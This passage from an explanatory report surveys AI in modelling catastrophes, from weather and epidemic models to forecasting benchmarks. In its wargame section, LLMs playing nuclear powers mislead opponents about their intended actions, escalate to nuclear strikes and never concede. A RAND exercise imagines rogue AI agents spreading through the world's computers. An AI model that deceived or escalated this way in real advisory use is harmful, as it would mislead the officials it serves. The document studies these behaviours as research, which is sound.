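The training data included examples of low pressure, because winter storms outside the tropics often have it. Those examples didn't help, apparently because winter storms work differently from tropical cyclones. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from condensing water vapour, and its winds rise steeply as pressure falls, while winter storms can combine very low pressure with modest winds.

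Training on strong tropical storms from other regions did help. The version of FourCastNet trained without strong western Pacific storms predicted that all 13 Category 5 storms there would intensify, and it did as well on 3 of them as the version trained on all the data. The version trained without strong Atlantic storms also did much better in the Atlantic than the version trained without strong storms from any region. FourCastNet had therefore learned something about strong storms that carried over from one region to another.

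It had not learned the physics, though. In a real cyclone, the pull of low pressure on the air roughly balances the forces from its rotation. The full version's forecasts also lacked this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, although they were fairly accurate. Accurate forecasts are therefore poor evidence that an AI has learned the laws behind the data.

FourCastNet is one of the older models and takes relatively little compute to train, which is why Sun and colleagues could train it 25 times. They expect other models to share the weakness because those models learn in the same way, but they have not shown this.

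### Record heat and the newest models

Research on newer models is more favourable, though its interpretation is disputed. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that AI models underestimate record-breaking heat more than a physical model does. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, objected that this study compared AI models that predict an average with a physical model that predicts one possible course of the weather. They instead compared ensembles of forecasts for 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the European physical ensemble, but only 9 to 17 per cent were hotter than every forecast from a Google model. The gap was smaller when they checked the forecasts against weather stations, with 62 to 63 per cent for the physical ensemble and 50 to 52 per cent for the two AI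 models they tested.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains much of the disagreement. Zhang's earlier study scored the models only when a record occurred, so a forecaster who predicted a record every day would do very well. The physical model predicts extremes more often and gives more false alarms, while the single-forecast AI models miss more real extremes, so the ranking depends on how heavily the score penalises each error. For a planner, the right penalties depend on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed disaster.

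These results are consistent with the FourCastNet experiment. Wessel and colleagues counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so the AI could have learned from similar heat elsewhere, much as FourCastNet learned from another ocean. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out that the AI may forecast less well in conditions outside its training data.

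Part of the weakness seems to remain in storm forecasts. For 2025 cyclones, Chalumeau and colleagues found that a Google model predicted location better than the physics-based European ensemble for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms they could compare, but it underestimated peak winds, which the ensemble predicted more accurately. It is still an open question whether such models can produce events more extreme than any in their training data, according to *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026).

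### Using physics to supply the missing extremes

If the record contains too few extreme events, a physical model can simulate more, but the most detailed climate models need too much computing power to run for long enough to produce many. A 1-in-1,000-year heat wave, for example, would occur on average only 0.4 times in 400 simulated summers.

*AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) uses AI to decide which climate simulations to continue. The method starts with 400 runs of a physical climate model called PlaSim. At regular intervals, a fast AI model forecasts which runs are heading towards a heat wave. The method copies those runs, with small variations, and stops the least promising ones. This produces many more heat waves than would occur by chance. To keep the copying from distorting the estimate of how rare they are, the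 final calculation gives a run that was duplicated once half as much weight.

PlaSim is simple enough that the team could check the method by running the model 50,000 times without such selection. The 400 guided runs gave accurate frequencies for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years, whereas 400 ordinary runs were accurate only for those as rare as about once in 50 years. For the rarest events, the method cut computing time by up to about a hundredfold.

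The team also tried using the AI alone. It was a climate emulator, trained on 100 years of PlaSim's output to imitate the model with much less computation. Over 50,000 runs, it got the frequency of heat waves wrong, even for those that occur about once every ten years. For France, it was right about heat waves that occur about once every 2,000 years, but only because its curve happened to cross the true one there. The emulator was good enough to rank simulations by how promising they looked, but not to replace them.

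In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) look for dangerous storms close to real ones by making small changes to the starting conditions of a past hurricane until a weather model produces the outcome they want. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In an altered version, Fiona followed a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the American coast in 2012, but with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. Emergency planners can use this as a scenario, but it doesn't show how likely such a storm is, and the model is too coarse to represent the storm's core.

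Developers can also add simulated extremes to an AI's training data. According to a press release carried by Smart Cities Dive, Sun's group found that as few as five such examples can substantially improve an AI model's forecasts of gray swans. Developers could then fill the gap with little extra data, provided that the simulated extremes are realistic. Lancelin and colleagues note that they did not test whether PlaSim's rare heat waves match real ones, and they kept its climate constant. Better sampling finds only the rare events that a model's equations allow, so it will not reveal a rapid ice-sheet collapse if the equations leave out the process that causes it.

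### Epidemic models written by AI

Epidemiologists have no equations as reliable as those for air and heat, so they try many kinds of model and combine them. AI can now write the models. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva et al., 2025) describes a Google system in which an LLM repeatedly rewrites a forecasting program. The system scores each new version on past data. It mostly develops the versions that score well, but sometimes explores less promising ones. The researchers also gave it descriptions of other teams' methods and asked it to combine them.

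They tested the system on forecasting Covid-19 hospital admissions in 52 American states and territories, up to three weeks ahead, in the 2024–25 season. The benchmark was the official ensemble, the successor to the one that forecast Covid deaths earlier in the pandemic. The AI-written forecasts had an average error score of 26, against 29 for the ensemble.

That lead was an artefact of revised data. Hospitals report late, and officials often revise the figures for recent weeks. The human teams had only the first figures, while Google's test, carried out after the season, used the corrected ones. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, sorted the forecasts by how much officials later changed the latest figure. The AI-written forecasts and the ensemble were equally good where the change was 1 per cent or less, but the AI's error was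 31 per cent lower where it was more than 25 per cent. Matching the ensemble was still impressive, because the ensemble combined the work of many expert teams.

Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) then ran a fairer test in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*. They submitted forecasts from a revised system in real time throughout the 2025–26 season, when nobody could have used corrected figures. A combination of the system's models matched or beat the official ensembles for influenza, Covid-19 and RSV, a common virus that affects the lungs. Bracher and Funk, who had no stake in the system, report that the combination ranked first for all three.

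AI can therefore write epidemic models that forecast familiar diseases a few weeks ahead at least as well as expert teams' models do. This could help places that have no such teams. But the system improves its programs by scoring them on past cases, and a new virus has no past cases to use. Martinson and colleagues say that the system still worked when data on RSV were scarce, but doctors had studied that virus for decades. In the first weeks of a new pandemic, AI could quickly write many models, but they would all depend on the same few uncertain estimates of how fast the virus spreads and how many people it kills.

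### Digital twins and countries with little data

A digital twin is a simulation that engineers keep up to date with measurements from the real system it represents. Railways and factories already use them. The European Commission's Destination Earth project aims to build one for the whole planet, including water flows and emissions from cities. An official could use it to see which districts would flood in a given storm, then add a sea wall to the simulation and run the storm again.

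An essay in E-International Relations (2025) warns that much of Africa, the Caribbean and parts of South-East Asia lack the detailed local data that such simulations need. If lenders and insurers rely on digital twins, they may pass over countries missing from them, leaving those countries with less money for the instruments needed to collect the data. The essay does not measure this cycle, but gaps in the underlying data are easy to find. Wessel and colleagues compared two standard reconstructions of the world's weather in 2022. One contained about 623,000 cases of record heat and the other about 796,000, but only about 317,000 appeared in both, and the two differed on where in Africa extreme heat had occurred. This is partly because one reconstruction is more detailed. Weather stations can help determine which is right only where there are enough of them.

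AI may narrow the gap. According to the Smart Cities Dive release, Sun's group found that AI models could use similar events elsewhere to forecast the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024, which had no local precedent. The United Nations Development Programme has piloted a digital twin of Pristina, the capital of Kosovo, using satellite data, free software and maps made by residents. But a model trained on heavy rain in other countries has no information about Dubai's drains, and a country without good records can't easily check a foreign model's predictions for it.

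Even a well-measured digital twin describes the present more reliably than it predicts the effects of a policy. New measurements constantly correct its estimates of today's rivers, but there are no measurements yet to correct its prediction of how a proposed dam would change them.

### Where physics and data run out

AI helps most where data are plentiful and feedback is frequent, as with hurricanes and seasonal diseases. These uses are valuable, but societies already have long experience with both threats. AI adds little to calculating an asteroid's orbit, though it may help astronomers find the asteroid.

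Some of the physics of severe climate change is reliable, but there is very little relevant data. No instrument has recorded a modern ice sheet passing the point at which its collapse would continue by itself. An emulator trained on the past century is therefore the wrong tool for such questions. It is better to use AI to guide a physical model towards dangerous outcomes, as long as the model includes the processes that matter. The same is true of the cooling that could follow a nuclear war. Physicists know how smoke blocks sunlight, but they don't know how much smoke a hundred burning cities would produce.

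An engineered pandemic is even harder to model because its designer could choose a combination of properties not found in any natural virus. Laboratory work might reveal some of these properties in advance, but not how the virus would spread through a population.

A type of event that has never happened before is the hardest to model because there are no past examples to train an AI on, to compare rival models against, or to hold back for validation. Physical simulation can supply artificial events for training, but those events can't show that the simulation is right.

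The best available substitute is the test Sun and colleagues used, which is to remove the worst event on record, rebuild the model without it, and check whether the model would have allowed for it. An institution could reasonably demand this test before relying on any model of a catastrophe. If the model fails, there is little reason to trust its estimates for events more extreme than those in its data. Passing shows only that it can allow for a surprise as large as those that have already happened, and an existential catastrophe would by definition be larger.

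## Can AI simulate how people and governments would respond?

A model of a pandemic or a nuclear crisis also has to include how people and governments respond. Modellers have usually had to guess these responses, as the Imperial College team did when it estimated how many households would comply with a request to quarantine. Some researchers now have LLMs act them out instead.

### How an LLM agent simulation works

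An LLM agent is an LLM with a role, a memory and a set of actions. In these simulations, each agent represents a person or a government. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), Li, Wertz and colleagues built a typical simulation to find out which changes to a social media feed would make people give more attention to reliable news.

The researchers created 15,000 agents, each with a persona, a short description that tells an LLM whom to play. They drew each agent's age, gender and education from real population figures. The agents used an imitation of Twitter (now X) filled with about 467,000 real posts. In every round, the program gave each agent a feed of 40 posts and a record of up to five earlier rounds, which served as its memory. The LLM then chose which posts to like, repost or comment on and which accounts to follow, and the program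 updated the agent's memory before the next round. After 20 rounds, the researchers compared the agents given an ordinary feed with those given an altered one.

These agents reacted to posts by real users. In many other simulations, the agents talk, trade or vote with one another, so one agent's output becomes part of another's input.

Older agent-based models follow the same loop, but a programmer writes the rule for every decision. In an epidemic model, the rule might be that a household stays at home once 1 per cent of its neighbourhood is ill. This is crude, but anyone can read the rule, change the 1 per cent to 2 and see what happens. An LLM agent can respond to things that no programmer listed, such as a rumour about a vaccine or a badly worded announcement, but nobody can read its rule for deciding, which lies somewhere among the LLM's billions of adjustable numbers.

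### Do the agents behave like people?

Li and colleagues' results are among the more encouraging. With an ordinary feed, agents engaged with news about 0.03 times per round. Adding two news posts to the feed raised this to 0.23, and adding four raised it to 0.36. Li and colleagues compared these results with a 2024 experiment in which another team added news to real people's feeds. News received more attention in both cases, and each extra percentage point of news in the feed raised news's share of attention by a similar amount.

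The comparison covers only the added posts, and it is loose because the human experiment measured how much news people watched, while the simulation counted likes, comments, reposts and follows. In the simulation's most striking result, putting the two added posts at the top of the feed instead of in random places increased engagement about sevenfold, but the researchers did not check that against human data. An LLM takes in all 40 posts at once, whereas a person scrolls and eventually stops, so there is little reason to expect a post's position to affect both in the same way. The evidence supports using such simulations to decide which ideas to test on people, as Li and colleagues recommend.

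In June 2026, *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro et al., 2026) reported a stricter test, in which LLM agents repeated a large experiment that people had already taken part in. Each player has several neighbours and in every round either cooperates with all of them or defects. Two neighbours who cooperate earn 7 points each. If only one cooperates, the defector earns 10 and the cooperator nothing, and if both defect, neither earns anything. This is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a famous puzzle in which each player is tempted to defect although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The prompts called the choices green and brown to make the puzzle harder for the LLMs to recognise.

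The researchers tried nine LLMs, which cooperated at very different rates, and continued with the one closest to the human results, a version of Meta's Llama 4. Its agents cooperated less and less in the early rounds and then settled at a steady level, as people had. On a grid where everyone had four neighbours, people cooperated 37 per cent of the time on average and the agents 29 per cent. Because the researchers picked the best of nine models after seeing the human data, the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

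The agents matched individual behaviour much less well. On the grid, people's cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, while the agents' had a standard deviation of only 7. On a second network, where some players had many more neighbours than others, the agents' spread was close to people's. But on both networks, the agents responded to their neighbours differently from people. After cooperating on the grid, an agent's chance of cooperating again differed by an average of 39 percentage points from that of a person whose neighbours had acted the same way. After defecting, agents on the grid responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite direction from people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random improved some of these measures but did not correct how the agents responded to their neighbours.

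This gap matters most when a simulation is used to test an intervention. Suppose that 40 per cent of sick people stay at home in both a real town and its simulation. In the real town, four in ten people always stay at home when sick, and the other six never do because they would lose their wages. In the simulated town, everyone stays at home on four occasions out of ten, depending on their mood. The government then considers sending text messages that would persuade anyone who is wavering. The messages might raise the rate to 60 per cent in the simulation, but they would achieve almost nothing in the real town, because hardly anyone there is wavering and the people who keep going to work need sick pay.

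Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues accept that a match at group level may help forecast a group outcome in conditions close to the original experiment. They argue that researchers also need to check how individuals differ and how each one decides if they want to predict how people would respond to a new incentive.

### Small changes and robustness audits

Even the group result can depend on details that few researchers would consider assumptions. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The persona was always a strategic player trying to earn as much as possible, but the researchers wrote it as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times. Changing only the format shifted the cooperation rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by as much as 76 percentage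 points, and that of another company's model by 1 point.

Small differences like these can grow when agents interact. If one agent reads its persona as slightly more selfish and defects in the first round, its opponent may retaliate, and the two may then defect for the rest of the game. A researcher who tried only one format might attribute this result to selfishness when the prompt's bullet points caused it.

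Ye and colleagues therefore call for robustness audits, in which researchers vary choices that should not affect the conclusion and report whether it still holds. An audit would cover the agents' personas and memories, how the agents interact, and features of the whole system, such as the shape of the network that connects them. A simulation used only to suggest ideas needs a few checks, one used to explain why something happens needs more, and one used to support a policy needs the most.

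A modest audit of three persona formats, three kinds of memory and four LLMs, with 30 runs of each combination, would take 1,080 runs. That requires little compute for a ten-round game but a lot for a simulated city. A simulation that passed the audit could still be inaccurate. The LLM that shifted by only 1 point might be consistently unlike people, so researchers still need human data for comparison.

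### People change when the policy changes

A simulation that passes all these tests under today's policies could still fail under a new one. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument, now known as the Lucas critique, in 1976 about the statistical models that governments used to plan economic policy. The models assumed that patterns in past data would continue under a different policy. But people had behaved as they did partly because of the old policy, so changing it could change those patterns.

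Suppose a country's hospitals have always kept 50 million masks in reserve because nobody else would supply them in an epidemic. The government plans a national stockpile of 100 million. A model based on the hospitals' past behaviour predicts a total of 150 million. But once the government promises to provide masks, hospitals have less reason to pay for storage. If they cut their own reserves to 10 million, the total is only 110 million. The prediction is too high because the data, though accurate, came from a period when there was no national stockpile.

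Lucas's remedy was to model what stays the same when the policy changes, mainly people's goals and the limits on what they can do, and to work out their new behaviour from that. LLM agents seem well suited to this. Under a hand-written rule, simulated hospitals would go on keeping 60 days' supply, whereas an agent playing a hospital manager could respond to news of the stockpile by cutting its own reserve to save money.

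It is hard to know whether the agent would give that reason as much weight as a real manager would. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, point out that many different decision rules can produce equally convincing conversation. The agent in the example could explain the hospital's incentives perfectly, and its explanation would sound just as sensible whether it cut the reserve by 10 per cent or by 90. Further training on people's accounts of themselves may improve how an agent describes its motives without making it act on them when incentives change. An LLM trained on many economics textbooks might even respond to incentives more strongly than busy managers do.

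Li and Tao also argue that much of what people do depends on their surroundings rather than on what others tell them. Hospital managers, for example, respond to budgets, inspectors and suppliers. If a simulation contains only conversation, the researcher has to add a new policy as a sentence in the prompt, and the result may depend on how that sentence is worded.

The best available way to check a simulation is to test it on a policy change that has already happened but that the LLM could not have read about in training. If the simulation correctly predicts how people responded, there is some reason to trust it on similar changes. Governments have changed sick pay and taxes many times, so researchers could assemble a good set of tests for those policies, but not for the first international agreement to halt AI development, which would have no close precedent.

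### Three AI models in a nuclear crisis

Crises between nuclear powers have few precedents too, and none has ended in nuclear war. The best-known attempt to simulate them with LLMs is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. He had GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival countries. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

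The two fictional countries resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has more nuclear warheads (1,944 against 347), and the other has a much larger army. In every turn, each model assesses the situation and predicts its opponent's next move. It then announces an intention and chooses an action, which need not match the announcement. Both sides move at the same time. The 30 possible actions range from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models see a description of each action but not its numerical rank. Sometimes an accident turns a nuclear-level action into a more extreme one, and only the side responsible knows it was unintended.

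In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use, meaning a strike on a military target, or went higher. In 16 games, at least one side went as far as threatening the other's cities. The models differed considerably:

| Share of each model's games in which it reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
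| A threat to destroy cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, and it did so once, in a scenario where both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice through accidents, after choosing actions that were already extreme.

No model made a concession in any game, even when it was losing, although the list of actions included eight, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. A losing model might reduce the violence, but the mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices.

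The models often misled one another. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. Once it turned to nuclear threats or strikes, it usually went further than it had announced. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty warnings might conceal a real attack, but still predicted another threat. GPT-5.2 then attacked.

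GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently when games had a deadline. It reached limited nuclear use in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. It lost all four games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of the eight games that had one. Payne concludes that a model which looks restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, some with higher stakes, so the deadline may not be the only cause. GPT-5.2's cooperation also shifted by 76 points when Ye and colleagues reformatted its persona, so it is hard to know how much of this behaviour would persist under different wording.

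Accounts of the study give conflicting figures, partly because it reports 95 per cent for two different results. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side reached limited nuclear use or higher in the same share. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the figure for signals, while Payne's remarks in the same press release use the one for nuclear use. The figure for use may be slightly too high, because two of the actions ranked above a limited strike are threats, so a game could count without either side using a nuclear weapon.

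The figures for deterrence are also inconsistent. According to King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, opponents backed down 25 per cent of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller weapons meant for military targets). In the paper, that percentage covers all nuclear-level actions, including signals. The rate for tactical use or higher is 18 per cent in the main text and 14 per cent, or 4 of 28 cases, in an appendix. On any of these figures, nuclear threats and strikes usually failed to make the other side retreat.

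### What the games are evidence of

The rules explain some of the escalation. After each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was wider. A big enough lead won the game. Conceding therefore tended to lose territory, and a full nuclear attack could win outright unless the other side launched one in the same turn. Some of the scenarios also warned that allies would desert a leader who backed down. But the rules can't explain everything, because when GPT-5.2 played itself in one of those scenarios, neither side went beyond nuclear signals in 40 turns.

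The set-up closely resembles the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which can serve as a rough check. That crisis ended when the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba. In return, the United States promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey. Players who never concede anything could not have reached that settlement.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to replacing the players in a wargame with LLMs. Ankit Panda studies nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Andrew Reddie is a wargaming expert at the University of California, Berkeley. They argue that games between LLMs provide evidence only about LLMs, not people. In their view, the point of a wargame is to study human judgement under pressure, including which intelligence the players ignore and whether working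 in a team makes them more aggressive. Afterwards the players discuss why they acted as they did, which Panda and Reddie consider essential to the analysis.

Panda and Reddie are not surprised that the models escalated. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after a few strikes. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on others believing them, while officials express their doubts in private, where their words never become training data. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie did not test it. Someone could test it by training a model on many more accounts of restraint and repeating the games.

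Companies train LLMs partly on human feedback, rewarding the answers that people rate highly. Payne suggests that this training made GPT-5.2 restrained, and that the pressure of a deadline then overcame the restraint. Panda and Reddie also misdescribe this suggestion, saying that Payne suspects the training of making the models escalate.

Their main objection is correct when it comes to predicting real leaders. Payne did not have people play the same games, so there is no human result to compare with. The nearest comparison Payne cites is a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which LLMs were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne thinks LLM games could become a powerful way to study crises once researchers know where the models' reasoning matches people's and where it differs. Until then, the 95 per cent figure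 is not evidence of how likely a real nuclear war is.

The objection has less force when the question is how AI advisers would behave. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026), but human strategists already use such systems for advice. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise predicts that AI will matter mainly by influencing how people think about escalation. A defence ministry considering an AI adviser needs to know whether it ever suggests a concession. The ministry should run the test on the model it plans to use, because newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested.

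### An AI playing Russia

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame held at George Mason University in Virginia in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries played their own side, and ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, escorted by warships, anchored in waters near Svalbard where Norway has the economic rights. The organisers' prompt told the AI how much weight to give each Russian institution. It also penalised actions likely to provoke NATO, displease China or cause unrest at home.

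The AI kept up a coherent campaign for the whole game. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic oil and staged film footage that portrayed Norway as the aggressor. The NATO players disagreed about whether to keep pressing or hold back. They and four outside experts on Russia recognised much of the AI's behaviour as typical of how Russia applies pressure without starting a war.

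They also found the AI too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or a sudden, disproportionate move, and its government had none of the delays, corruption and bad information that hamper the real one. The AI also made factual mistakes. It offered Poland cheap liquefied gas, although Russia sells none there, and justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" with a maritime treaty that has no provision for one.

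AI leaders reached the nuclear level in almost every game in Payne's study, but in the George Mason simulation the AI never threatened to. The two used different models and scenarios, but they also set different incentives. Payne's rules rewarded the more extreme action, while the George Mason prompt penalised it. The organisers could presumably have made their Russia more reckless by changing a few lines of the prompt, and Wolfe recommends adding triggers such as humiliation. But then the designers would be deciding how reckless Russia is, which is one of the things a planner would want to learn from the simulation.

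The game did reveal something about NATO, because the officers and their disagreement were real. An AI opponent can expose a weakness in the other side's plans by making moves that Russia could plausibly make, even if it doesn't predict Russia correctly. Experts can judge whether a move is plausible more easily than they can judge how likely it is.

### What human players can show

RAND runs exercises in which people play every role. In its Infinite Potential series, 10 to 16 participants spend two hours responding to a crisis caused by advanced AI, usually as senior officials advising the American president. Rich Girven of RAND reports that the team ran 52 of these exercises in about a year, using nine scenarios, and says their goal is preparedness rather than prediction.

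*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The players first learn of a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the story, they learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's computers. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so they concluded that the government needs a way to identify the attacker quickly. They also asked for backup communications and an advance plan for finding infected systems and shutting them down. A government can act on these suggestions without knowing how likely the scenario is.

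*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a companion report with the same main title, covers six runs of another scenario. China announces a $200 billion programme to build, within 12 months, artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. An American company then claims it has already built AGI and asks the government for help. Players who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response. Those more worried about AI's threat to humanity were more willing to seek an understanding with China, even if the United States lost some of its lead as a result. The advice a president receives could therefore depend heavily on which advisers are present.

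Six runs are too few to show how common each response would be. If three of six groups chose to negotiate, the share among all similar groups could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 88 per cent. The players also know that nobody will die if they are wrong. Smith and colleagues plan to judge which policies are best once they have enough runs. More runs would give a more precise picture of what such players recommend, but would not show whether the recommendations would work. RAND writes the scenario in advance, and the exercise does not simulate the consequences of the players' advice.

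AI could make such exercises cheaper, so that many more groups could take part. Panda and Reddie suggest using LLMs to draft scenarios, prepare answers to questions players are likely to ask, and propose enemy responses for people to consider. LLMs could also search hundreds of pages of notes for moments when players' stated reasons did not match their actions. These tasks don't require an LLM to predict what a real president would decide.

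## How far ahead can AI forecast?

A government can't prepare equally for a dozen possible crises, so it needs to know how likely each one is. It can get that from forecasts, but not from simulations and exercises. AI now forecasts events a few months ahead about as well as the best human forecasters. Planning for existential threats requires forecasts that hold for decades, and there is much less evidence about how well AI can make those.

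### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance that a ceasefire will last until June. If it lasts, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it collapses, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. A forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best average score by giving the probability they really believe.

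One question is a poor test of a forecaster, because even a perfect forecaster's 90 per cent forecasts should fail one time in ten. Researchers therefore average the score over many questions. They also check calibration, meaning whether events given a 20 per cent chance happen about 20 per cent of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The crowds' forecasts were generally well calibrated but systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

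### How an AI forecaster works

The best AI forecasters are programs that use several LLMs. One question in a 2026 tournament was whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March. A system like the one from the start-up Cassi first breaks such a question into smaller ones, including how long similar companies took to file and whether OpenAI had hired banks. It then searches for recent information and discards whatever is old or irrelevant. Several LLMs each make a forecast from the remaining information, and another LLM examines their reasoning and settles on a final probability. Simpler systems take the median forecast, which limits the effect of one extreme answer. If three LLMs answer 4, 7 and 30 per cent, the median is 7.

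The forecasting platform Metaculus gives every LLM it tests nearly the same instructions. The LLM must note how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the event could happen, and one way it could fail to happen. It must also put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for most questions, but it could mislead a forecaster about sudden change.

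AI's great advantage is how much it can read. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen describes its system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and following Vatican newsletters for another. AI can also be faster and cheaper. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a forecast from a group of top human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch needs ten minutes and a few dollars. Developers can also improve a system by giving it a snapshot of old data, having it forecast events that have since happened, and adjusting it based on the results.

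AI forecasters are weaker at reading people's intentions. In *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents*, human experts examined the forecasters' strategic reasoning and found that it failed mainly in assessing political and business leaders' incentives and in judging whether those leaders would carry out their stated plans. Forecasts of war depend heavily on both judgments.

### Level with the best people, a few months ahead

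ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who were among the most accurate in past forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Half of the test's questions are about data series such as share prices. The other half come from forecasting platforms, including prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. AI had caught up on the data questions in May. By July, Cassi's system also ranked slightly above the superforecasters on the market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

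On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a four-month forecasting contest open to people and machines. AIs also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours. But the people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

Metaculus runs a stricter comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. They had led by 1.25 points in the spring and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI could overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

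The comparison depends on choosing good AI systems. A team of all 274 AI entrants trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the July announcement in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters had answered ForecastBench's questions only once, in July 2024, so the organisers had to compare them statistically with AI systems answering different questions two years later. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss a question and revise their answers. The Metaculus results mostly avoid the problem of the old baseline, since the professionals' forecasts were new. The Cup also rewards updating, because entrants score more the longer they stay close to the right answer. The results are less informative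 about teamwork, because the Cup's winner did not have to beat a team of superforecasters.

Good Judgment also objected that some of the "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, could be answered from a database, and that few resembled the problems decision-makers bring to the company. This objection still applies to later results, because typical Metaculus questions this year included how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter.

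The most serious objection was that AI systems might be copying the market. ForecastBench shows entrants a recent market price, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that an older model, GPT-4.5, submitted exactly that price for 26 of 122 questions. In August, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the prices shown to entrants and found that 442 did worse than copying would have. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters showed good evidence of doing better, and neither result holds after correcting for the number of entries tested. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, so the objection weakens the human baseline too.

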